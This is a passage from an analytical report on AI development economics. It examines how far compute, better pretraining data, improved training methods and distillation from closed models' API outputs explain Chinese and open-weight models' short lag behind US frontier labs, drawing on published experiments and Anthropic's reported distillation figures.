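| 10 months | 1.3 | none | 1.7 | none |

Whether the catch-up needs a special explanation therefore depends largely on which lag estimate is right. If the lag is four months, the figure Patel used, followers need a boost of about three- to fourfold even if they get all new data and methods immediately. Ho's guess of a several-fold saving from rivals' outputs would be about enough. If the lag is eight to ten months, as found on private benchmarks, followers with the same immediate access need at most about a twofold boost, and possibly none. The best estimate for general ability, six to eight months, falls in between.

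Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. This average is close to the shorter of the two predictions. The average lag for open-weight models over much of the same period was only three months, but that figure includes Llama 3.1 405B from Meta, which had no shortage of chips.

The calculation assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that the ratio between the companies stays constant, and that better data and methods save both sides the same proportion of compute. The required boosts also depend heavily on the ratio, K. If K is 20, they all double, and even an eight-month lag requires a factor of 3.8 or 1.7. A zero delay is also unrealistic, since a new training run alone takes about three months.

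The assumption about delay also means compute can't be the whole explanation, because followers stay a fixed distance behind only if they keep obtaining, or independently finding, data and methods about as good as the leaders'. The calculation doesn't show whether those come from an API, published papers or the followers' own work. Patel could accept a predicted gap of seven to eleven months and still argue that data produced most of the software progress used to calculate it.

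### Why the lag has stayed level

A constant compute ratio produces a constant lag, however fast both sides improve. This fits the record since early 2025, and Ho weakly guesses that this is why the gap in capabilities has changed so little. An explanation based on training methods or data would need the added assumption that followers' access to them stayed about the same.

But the ratio may be growing. DeepSeek used about three times as much compute for V4 Pro in April 2026 as for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Its compute therefore grew a little over twofold a year, while the trend at the frontier is fivefold. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their total compute faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch AI expected that to continue in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American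 one.

At the growth rates used above, each doubling of K adds between two and a little over three months to the predicted lag. A single doubling would be hard to detect because estimates of the lag already differ by several months, but repeated doublings would be noticeable. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert is surprised that closed models' advantage did not grow from the second half of 2025 onwards, given the differences in compute.

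One possible reason is that leaders did not put all their new chips into larger models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 reversed the earlier pattern in which each new GPT was far larger than the last. Another possible reason is that some of the extra compute produces abilities that the ECI doesn't measure. Lambert considers closed models more robust and more useful in general than open-weight models with similar scores.

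Lambert expects Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding difficulties, perhaps as early as late 2026, and their models to show the effects three to nine months later. Those difficulties would test the compute explanation. If that explanation is right, a developer whose training budget halves relative to the leaders', while its access to data and methods stays the same, should fall about two to three months further behind.

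## How much past progress came from better data

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and Han, September 2026) is the most direct comparison so far of better data and better training methods. It found that between 2019 and 2025, newer data cut the compute that small models needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while newer methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The test closely follows one that Beren Millidge proposed in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), where he bet that the datasets would matter more.

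### Old recipes on new text

For each of the seven years, Patel and Han chose one published training recipe and one public text dataset. The oldest recipe is GPT-2's, and the newest comes from OLMo-2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Between the two, developers changed the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the starting values of the parameters and how the model represents each token's position.

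The text changed at least as much. OpenWebText, the collection for 2019, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, the collection for 2025, comes from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a classifier trained to pick the pages most likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han trained models with five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. A smaller model can be trained on more text with the same compute, so they tried several model sizes at each budget and kept the one with the lowest prediction error on unseen text from the same collection. They then scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, and compared how much compute different recipes and collections needed to reach the same score.

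Averaged over six years, the gains were a factor of 1.51 a year from data and 1.24 a year from methods. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain.

The gain from data seems to come almost entirely from what the text contains, not how much of it there is. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. OpenWebText already had more tokens than that, so the much larger size of later collections made little difference.

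Newer collections were not always better, though. The Pile, from 2020, did much worse than OpenWebText. It mixes 22 sources, including patents, court opinions and parliamentary debates, and little of that helps with everyday multiple-choice questions in English. Patel and Han expect that very different data would have done best on tests of coding or problem-solving. So part of the improvement they measure in data comes from how well the text suits these ten tests.

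### Gains that overlap

If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold (12.0 × 3.7). But when Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 text with the 2025 recipe on 2025 text, the joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since one standard deviation either way (1.49 to 1.65 a year) gives a range of 11- to 20-fold.

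Because of the missing factor of three, data's share of the joint gain depends on which change comes first. A developer that switched to the new data first would gain a factor of 12, and the new methods would then add only about 1.25, so data would account for 92% of the joint gain on a logarithmic scale. If the developer switched to the new methods first, it would gain a factor of 3.7 from them and about four from the data, which lowers data's share to 52%. These shares are rough, because a gain can vary with the score at which one measures it, but data accounts for more than half in both cases. Every serious developer today uses methods much newer than GPT-2's, so the fourfold gain is probably the better guide to how much improved text helped them.

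Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and text at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and fitted a simple formula to the scores:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the text

The formula explains 88% of the variation (R² = 0.88), which leaves 12% for interactions and noise.

An additive formula can fit the scores well even when the benefits of two improvements overlap heavily. Suppose the old recipe on old text scores 40. The new recipe alone raises the score to 46, the new text alone raises it to 52, and the two together raise it to 54. The new recipe adds six points on old text but only two on new text, a third as much, yet the additive formula still explains 97% of the variation among the four scores. The good fit therefore doesn't contradict the shortfall in the joint gain, and the joint gain is better evidence of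 how much compute each improvement saves.

### What small models leave out

The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 600,000 times less compute than Kimi K2.5. Patel and Han think this small scale probably understates the value of methods, whose main contribution may have been to make larger runs possible. As models grow, memory runs out and training becomes unstable. A change that prevents these failures is very useful in a large run but produces no measurable gain in a small one.

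The Russian technology company Yandex ran into a failure of this kind. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), its engineers used small experiments to predict the best learning rate for a model with 80 billion parameters. At that rate, the outputs of the large model's experts grew rapidly and the training error jumped, which had not happened in the smaller models. The engineers solved the problem by adding a penalty for very large outputs. The penalty had no measurable effect on benchmark scores, so a small-scale test would have shown no benefit from it.

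OLMo-2, the newest recipe tested, also lacks some methods that followers use, such as the mixture-of-experts layers and Muon optimiser in Kimi K2. If mixture-of-experts doubles efficiency and Muon multiplies it by another 1.5, as some of the estimates above suggest, the total gain from methods rises from a factor of 3.7 to about 11, nearly the same as the gain from data. The real figure would probably be lower because gains overlap. The estimate for data is incomplete too, because Patel and Han did not test synthetic data or text written by hired experts.

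Learning rates add further uncertainty. Patel and Han tuned them at a few model sizes and used a fitted formula for the rest, except for OLMo-2, whose developers had published settings for small models. Patel and Han expect the true uncertainty about methods to be larger than their error bars show.

Yandex has since separated the effects of data and methods on a much larger scale. It trained its 80-billion-parameter model four times from scratch, each time on 2 trillion tokens. With 3 billion parameters active per token, each run took about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 3,600 times as much as Patel and Han's largest run. The baseline combined an older Yandex corpus with the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. Each later run kept the earlier changes and added another.

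| Configuration | Factual knowledge | Mathematics | Programming | Exam questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.3 | 68.8 | 74.7 | 53.4 | 63.0 |
| New data added | 60.1 | 72.8 | 79.2 | 55.8 | 67.0 |
| New architecture added | 61.4 | 72.1 | 82.0 | 59.1 | 68.6 |
| New hyperparameters added | 62.3 | 75.4 | 80.7 | 58.1 | 69.1 |

New data produced 3.9 of the 6.1 points gained on average, or 64%. That is close to the two thirds in Patel and Han's experiment, although their experiment measured savings in compute, not points on a test. New data was also the only change that improved all 13 individual results. On exam questions, however, the new architecture added more than the new data did.

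The experiment favours data in two ways. Yandex always changed the data first, so any overlap between the gains from data and those from other changes is credited to data. It also chose much of the new text to fill gaps in the model's factual knowledge, and all the tests in the factual group are its own, in Russian. The baseline architecture was already modern, so the experiment measures one company's recent improvements, not the field's progress over time.

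A comparison with NVIDIA's runs also suggests that the content of the training text still matters in larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites three models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on 1 trillion tokens from a different public collection. Their average scores across ten tasks were 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2. The seven-point spread exceeds the gain from the architectural change that the paper proposes, so its own experiments hold the data fixed.

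Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for very large models, because they have spare capacity and can sort useful text from rubbish themselves. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested a version of this idea in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five filters of the kind developers use. The strictest kept 2.1% of the text. Unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better on it than on any of the filtered versions when trained for long enough.

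Filtered data eventually does worse than the full sample because so little of it is left. The strictest filter left about 14 million tokens, which a model has to see repeatedly, while the full sample still contains text it hasn't seen. Larger models even learned from extra documents whose words Mohri and colleagues had shuffled at random, presumably because related words still appeared together.

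Real training runs are still far from this limit. Mohri and colleagues predict that, for a full archive of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered text might start to beat training on text from a standard filter at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 2,000 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, the largest known run. Filtering should still have helped the models that have caught up since 2025.

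Data improvements that help in small training runs can also fail to help in large ones. Yandex found that rewriting encyclopedia articles in several styles helped its model learn facts in short training runs. The gains did not appear in longer runs with a much larger corpus, apparently because each useful fact made up a smaller share of the text. They returned only when Yandex rewrote a much broader set of documents.

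### Two old discoveries behind most of the gains in methods

Patel and Han compare whole recipes, but in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace gains to individual inventions. They started from an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues that language models became about 22,000 times as compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Most of the inventions Gundlach and colleagues tested contributed little. In a model with 3.6 million parameters, a newer way of encoding token positions cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function (a step inside each layer) cut it by 1.17, and the choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference. Reverting four such changes at once raised the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33, although the separate effects multiply to about 3.5. Patel and Han's joint gain fell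 short in a similar way. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that swapping one part of a training recipe at a time exaggerates what each part contributes, because the parts are adapted to one another, just as a Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T.

The large gains came from two changes. One was replacing the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time, with the Transformer. For the same prediction error, the Transformer needed about six times less compute than the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the fitted curves to the largest 2025 models in the data gives a factor of 846.

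The other large gain came from rebalancing model size against data, a correction made by the Chinchilla paper in 2022. Under the old rule, from a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues, the number of parameters grew with compute C as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens only as C^0.27, when the two should grow at roughly the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute wasted under the old rule, which gives a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 9 at 2 × 10²³ and 46 at 10²⁵, roughly the compute used for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The rebalancing counts as a gain in methods, since model size is a hyperparameter, but it worked by giving each model far more text.

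In the first version of the study, the gains totaled 6,930-fold. These two changes accounted for 2,700-fold, leaving a factor of about three unexplained. A 2026 revision lowered the total to 3,360-fold and raised the unexplained factor to 6.5.

Both totals are uncertain. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Epoch AI describes extending their results to 10²³ as heroic. The total depends heavily on how much faster the Transformer's error falls than the LSTM's as compute grows. If that difference is 25% larger or smaller, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even when the curves are made to pass through a measured result. The lower figure leaves a factor of 45 unexplained, and the higher one exceeds the factor of 22,000 that the study set out to explain.

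The finding that these gains grow with compute is more secure, because the gap between the Transformer and the LSTM widens in the experiments themselves. It also means that measured progress in methods can come from building larger models. If developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then invented nothing, but kept building larger models, their advantage over LSTMs would have grown every year. Analysts using the usual accounting would have counted this growth as a steady stream of new algorithms. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the study's estimate for 2017 to 2025 is 21,400-fold when compute grows as it actually did, but only 155-fold when compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once there is too little training compute to exploit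 them.

Gains that depend on scale favour the companies with the most chips. In the study's fitted curves, error falls as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. If two companies both switched from LSTMs to Transformers and one had ten times the compute, its lead would grow from a factor of ten to about 24 (10^(0.093/0.067)), measured by the compute LSTMs would need to reach the same error.

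The two large gains also can't explain the recent catch-up because all the companies now competing have both. Google published the Transformer in 2017, and the Chinchilla result came out in 2022. The smaller improvements made since then could distinguish the companies. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes estimates that, apart from these two gains, improvements to the core learning algorithm have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018. He allows up to a factor of three for mixture-of-experts, 1.5 for the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested and two for everything they missed, which multiply to nine.

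Excluding mixture-of-experts, Byrnes's figures leave a factor of three, close to the 3.7 that Patel and Han measured. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but Byrnes relies on Gundlach and colleagues for much of the estimate and has no experience training language models.

The entry for mixture-of-experts is the most likely to be too low. Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. The studies disagree on the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute. DeepSeek and Moonshot have pushed this design especially far. If the higher figures are right, methods have contributed considerably more since 2018 than Byrnes allows.

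### Why prediction error misses better data

Gundlach and colleagues' study measures efficiency by prediction error on a fixed kind of text, which hardly reflects improvements in data. The study's unexplained factor of three to seven over 11 years is therefore not a measure of data's contribution, and its small size next to the factor of thousands for methods doesn't show that data mattered little.

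Prediction error, or loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose 2% of the test text is mathematics, and a better dataset lowers the error on that part from 2.0 to 1.5. The average over the whole text falls by only 0.01, although the model may now solve many more mathematics problems. A dataset can also raise the error on ordinary web pages by including fewer of them, and still produce a model that people find far more useful.

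Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on samples of one public web collection, C4, and tested them on text from the same collection, so their experiments could not detect a gain from better data. For that they rely on other people's results, which put most common web datasets within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. The 22,000-fold estimate is based on prediction error, according to Byrnes, so it also leaves out most of what better data contributed.

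Alex Fogelson, one of the study's co-authors, objected to this reading in a LessWrong discussion. Fogelson wrote that the study does not claim that data must fill the remaining gap, let alone that data explains the broader improvement in capabilities. In Fogelson's view, many specific changes produced many specific improvements, which are hard to add up in the same units. The gap could also come from better ways of splitting text into tokens, or from many small inventions that nobody tested.

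Yandex's engineers found that prediction error can be a poor guide to benchmark results even within one project. When they ranked their trial models by error on unseen documents from the training corpus, the ranking agreed with benchmark results only 42% of the time. Agreement rose to 87–94% when they measured error on text chosen for its relevance to the benchmarks. This problem also affects the filtering experiment, because Mohri and colleagues judged their models mainly by prediction error. They cite earlier work that found filtering may improve benchmark scores without lowering error on high-quality text.

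Patel and Han avoided this problem by scoring their models on benchmarks, but benchmarks have the opposite bias, since training on data that resembles the questions raises scores. Some of the disagreement about whether data or methods drove progress therefore comes from measuring progress differently. Nearly all the gains in efficiency came from methods when measured by prediction error, while most of the gains in small models came from data when measured by benchmark scores.

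### How fast software improves each year

Experiments give much lower rates of software progress than studies that compare released models.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Methods alone, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.24 |
| Patel and Han | Data alone, same models | 1.51 |
| Patel and Han | Data and methods together | 1.57 |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core learning methods since 2018, without the Transformer or rebalancing | under 1.3 |
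| Gundlach and colleagues | Mainly methods, 2012–2023, with compute growing | 2.2, or 2.1 after revision |
| Forethought | The same study's gains for 2017–2025, with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.9 |
| Amodei | Methods and better use of hardware, 2025 | about 4 |
| Epoch AI | Data and methods, including post-training | about 10 (80% interval 2 to 50) |

Ho's review for Epoch AI collects four studies of released models, which mostly cover gains from pretraining. Their central estimates of the gain in compute efficiency range from threefold to sixteenfold a year. Such estimates can be absurd when there are few models to compare and their compute is poorly known. By Ho's figures, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around five times less compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve fivefold each month, or more than 200-million-fold in a year.

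Some of the studies fit one statistical formula to all the models, which tends to assume that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could have made Ho's earlier estimate up to nine times too high. Ho still thinks a gain of several-fold a year is likely, because different methods support it. In one simple comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad knowledge test, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

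On a logarithmic scale, Patel and Han's factor of 15 is about a fifth of the total progress over six years if the yearly gain was tenfold, and about two fifths if it was threefold. So even if data produced most of the gains in their experiment, those gains amount to less than half of the estimated progress.

Some of the rest may come from methods that help only in large training runs, and some from synthetic data and distillation. Epoch AI thinks data quality and dependence on scale were both important. Ho gives one reason to favour data as the explanation for recent progress. Models improved over the year before the review without much growth in training compute, and methods that need more compute to be useful can't easily explain that.

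### The missing experiment on post-training

These experiments all study pretraining, and most use public text. The recent catch-up depends heavily on post-training, which turned DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model R1. Patel and Han themselves say that much of the progress of the last two years came from reinforcement learning.

The gains from post-training appear to be large. An analysis in Ho's review estimates that the first reasoning models were worth about a tenfold saving in compute on difficult science and mathematics questions. That single step is almost as large as the twelvefold gain Patel and Han found from six years of better pretraining text. Another study in the review found that other individual post-training improvements were usually worth a five- to thirtyfold saving. But nobody outside the companies knows how much compute most developers use for post-training, so these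 figures can't be turned into a reliable yearly rate.

Such gains are also hard to divide between data and methods. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge argues that the success of reinforcement learning was in large part a breakthrough in data, because pretrained models had become good enough to solve some of the tasks unaided. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues conversely that the training tasks would have been useless before somebody invented the method. Both are right, so in reinforcement learning the joint gain from data and methods can be larger than the product of the separate gains, whereas in Patel and Han's experiment it was smaller.

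An experiment could in principle combine each reinforcement learning method, old and new, with both old and new sets of tasks, but it would be much harder to run on a small budget than the pretraining version. Small models fail at most of the tasks, so they have few successes to learn from. Forethought also suspects that the gains from reinforcement learning depend strongly on scale, though it knows of no conclusive evidence. Yandex comes closest to connecting the two stages. It found that adding records of agents using tools to the last stage of pretraining made the model a better agent after fine-tuning, but its four-way comparison of data, architecture and hyperparameters covers only general pretraining.

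The pretraining results also don't support the part of Patel's argument about APIs. Anyone can download the collections that Patel and Han used, so followers could have achieved this twelvefold gain without prompting a closed model.

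## What a rival can learn from a model's answers

Developers trying to catch up have most to gain from a closed model's API in post-training, where good worked solutions are scarce and expensive. Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at mathematics. It chooses perhaps 100,000 problems that its own model often gets wrong, sends them to the stronger model, and stores the answers, usually several for each problem. A program then discards duplicates and any answer with the wrong final result. The developer fine-tunes its model on the remaining solutions before moving on to reinforcement learning.

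During fine-tuning, the software adjusts the parameters to make this quantity small for each prompt x and stored answer y:

loss = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over the answer's T tokens

Here p is the probability that the follower's model gives to the token the stronger model wrote. The follower needs only the text of the answer to calculate the loss.

Filtering out wrong answers can make the training set more accurate than the stronger model that wrote it. If that model solves a problem 70% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of four attempts will be correct 99% of the time (1 − 0.3⁴). The real figure is lower, because a model that fails a hard problem once is likely to fail it again.

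In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small project of this kind. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with the cheaper GPT-4o mini, and used the 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters found the paper while reviewing more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. AsiaOne carried the Reuters report in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

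### Reasoning, agent sessions, grading and cleaning

Followers use closed models for several different purposes, the best known of which is collecting worked reasoning. A bare answer of "42" teaches a model little about how to solve the next problem because it leaves out the steps that a full solution shows. Closed developers now hide most of this reasoning. Early public research on reasoning had relied on Gemini's reasoning, and Nathan Lambert suspects in Interconnects that Google stopped showing it for fear of distillation. Many APIs still return a summary, and *The Distillation Game* (2026) found that a student model learns less from summaries than from full reasoning, but generally more than from answers alone.

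Agent sessions are records of a model using tools. An agent fixing a software bug, for example, reads an error message, opens a file, changes a line and reruns the tests. A rival's model can learn from the record which action to take at each point. Lambert thought these sessions were the most valuable thing to collect from Claude in February 2026, because no other model was quite as good an all-round agent as Claude Opus 4.6. He expected that advantage to fade within months.

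A closed model can also grade the follower's model during reinforcement learning. The follower's model writes a report, the closed model scores it against a rubric, and the score becomes the reward. The closed model may produce only a few tokens per report, but they determine what the follower's model learns.

The last common job is cleaning and rewriting text that the developer already has. Lambert says most distillation is of this fairly benign sort, in which a developer generates many tokens of a model's output to get a few good tokens of training data. Many APIs can do the work, though one is usually best. The documents Reuters reviewed include a similar mixed case from April 2025. Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models.

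### From copying style to copying a way of working

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a 2023 paper by Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace and colleagues, found that open models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but not its factual accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the collected answers barely covered. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more from building better pretrained models than from imitating closed ones.

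Followers now start from much better pretrained models, and the text they collect may now contain long reasoning. A reasoning model tries an approach, checks the result, and backs up if it is wrong. A student model that copies this style also learns this method, which can raise its accuracy without adding knowledge.

*ReJump* (2025) found evidence of this on competition mathematics and on a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to make 24. In most cases the distilled models reasoned more like their teachers than like the base models they had started from. Each solution they tried was less likely to be right than one from the base model, but they got more final answers right because they tried more, and more varied, solutions and checked their work more often. They also picked up their teachers' faults, including a tendency to overthink.

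A student model can learn even from flawed examples. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites studies in which the logical structure of a solution mattered more than its correctness, and others in which small, high-quality datasets were enough. These findings make sense if the pretrained model already has most of the knowledge it needs and the examples mainly teach it how to use that knowledge, rather than new facts.

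*The Distillation Game* tries to separate the value of the reasoning from the value of the answers. It reports scores for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems, before and after fine-tuning.

| Training material | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
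| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

On the easy problems, reasoning from any of the three closed models raised the score by about 50 points more than answers alone did. Some of that gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected form, which almost any set of examples would teach. The untrained model scored below 1% on grade-school arithmetic, which suggests that it often failed to do this.

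On the competition problems, reasoning added only one to five points over answers alone. A model with three billion parameters may be too small to follow a solution to a hard problem. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* notes that student models in earlier work also failed to learn from overly complex examples. Flagship open-weight models are hundreds of times larger, so this limit should affect them much less.

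### What R1 passed on to smaller models

DeepSeek ran the best-known experiment of this kind in January 2025, when it fine-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on solutions from its own DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI gives the fine-tuned models' scores on AIME (a contest for strong high-school students), MATH, and GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
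|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model scored within five points of R1. On GPQA, it scored 22 points lower than R1, and the smallest model scored only nine points above the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four options. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH.

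The difference probably arises because a solver can work out many MATH problems from a few rules, while GPQA also requires a good deal of specialist science, which a small model has less room to store. The two smallest students had a further advantage on MATH because DeepSeek started them from versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had already trained further on mathematics. The large saving on MATH is therefore a poor guide to how much a follower gains in general ability.

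The students also depended on pretraining that took a lot of compute. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb the 32-billion-parameter model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used little compute to add reasoning ability to a model that had already taken nearly as much compute as R1.

This experiment seems to have used R1's written solutions, not its full token probabilities as Epoch AI states in a footnote. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* describes fine-tuning on the written solutions, and Epoch itself counts the training material as 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each. A customer could do the same with any model that returns its reasoning, but could not repeat the experiment through another company's API if it required full token probabilities.

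Evidence about broad ability is weaker. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on the reduction in tokens from distillation in that case. Better filtering of the other data, for example, could account for some of the reduction.

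OpenAI's "mini" models are another rough guide. Judging by their speed, they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although mini models often do worse on questions that require recalling facts. OpenAI has unlimited access to its own models' full probabilities and hidden reasoning, so an outsider would probably do worse. Ho's guess of a several-fold saving for followers rests mainly on these few cases.

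### Borrowed solutions or the model's own attempts

A small model can learn to reason from a stronger model's solutions, which is called distillation, or from its own attempts, through reinforcement learning. Distillation worked better in two experiments, but by very different margins. DeepSeek tried both methods on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The copy that learned from the solutions of DeepSeek's R1 model averaged 71.55 across the benchmarks, while the copy that had only reinforcement learning averaged 58.45, according to *Scale or Reason?* (2025). The French developer Mistral found a much smaller advantage in a 24-billion-parameter model, which averaged 60.71 with distillation and 58.91 with reinforcement learning.

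In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by contrast, Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters reasoned more accurately when trained by reinforcement learning than when trained by distillation.

Differences in the training material could explain much of the conflict. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples from R1. In the opposing study's extra trials on its smallest model, a harder set of questions improved distillation, but two other sets, including 1,000 contest problems, did not. The quality of the reinforcement learning also matters. At 32 billion parameters, the study compared distillation with another team's state-of-the-art model because a simpler recipe did less well at that size. So distillation can win or lose depending on how good the borrowed answers are and how well the reinforcement learning is run.

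A stronger model isn't always a better teacher, either. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers with nearly identical accuracy, 58.98 and 58.92, the second of which had also learned to keep its reasoning short. A student reached an accuracy of 58.96 when it learned from the first teacher but 56.88 when it learned from the second, apparently because the second skipped steps that the student still needed. The method uses the teacher's preferences for individual tokens, which differs from training on API answers. But Lambert reports that researchers have often seen a particular teacher's outputs make a student unexpectedly worse, and he considers choosing and using teacher outputs a research problem in its own right.

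It is also unclear how far a student model can surpass its teacher. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* cites work that found the teacher's ability limits the student's. But Lambert points out that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from unfinished versions of Opus. Filtering the training data and doing reinforcement learning after distillation both help a student surpass its teacher.

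All these experiments except Lambert's example involve small or medium-sized student models. Moonshot and DeepSeek are training models with more than a trillion parameters, and no leading developer seems to have published a comparison of the same flagship model trained with and without a closed model's answers.

### How much followers have collected

The best public figures on the scale of this collection come from Anthropic. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models, in breach of Anthropic's terms. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen team had collected nearly 29 million more between April and June, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026).

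Lambert converted the February figures into tokens by assuming that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. This gives a total of roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The table applies the same assumption to each company.

| Developer | Exchanges | Tokens, on Lambert's assumption | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
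| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130–325 billion | agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 290–720 billion | agents, software engineering, long tasks |

The token figures could easily be several times too high. If the average exchange had 1,000 tokens, the four companies together would have collected about 45 billion. US security agencies say only that six Chinese developers have taken "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk.

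Lambert thinks a few hundred billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, since Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set had 20 billion. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges had a negligible effect on its V4 model and were probably the work of a small team. He may be underestimating their effect, because on his own assumption they contain up to 3.8 billion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used to train the Qwen models on R1's reasoning. But some of the exchanges were for grading or for rewording politically sensitive answers, and V4 was far more capable than the Qwen models, so it had less to learn from such a set.

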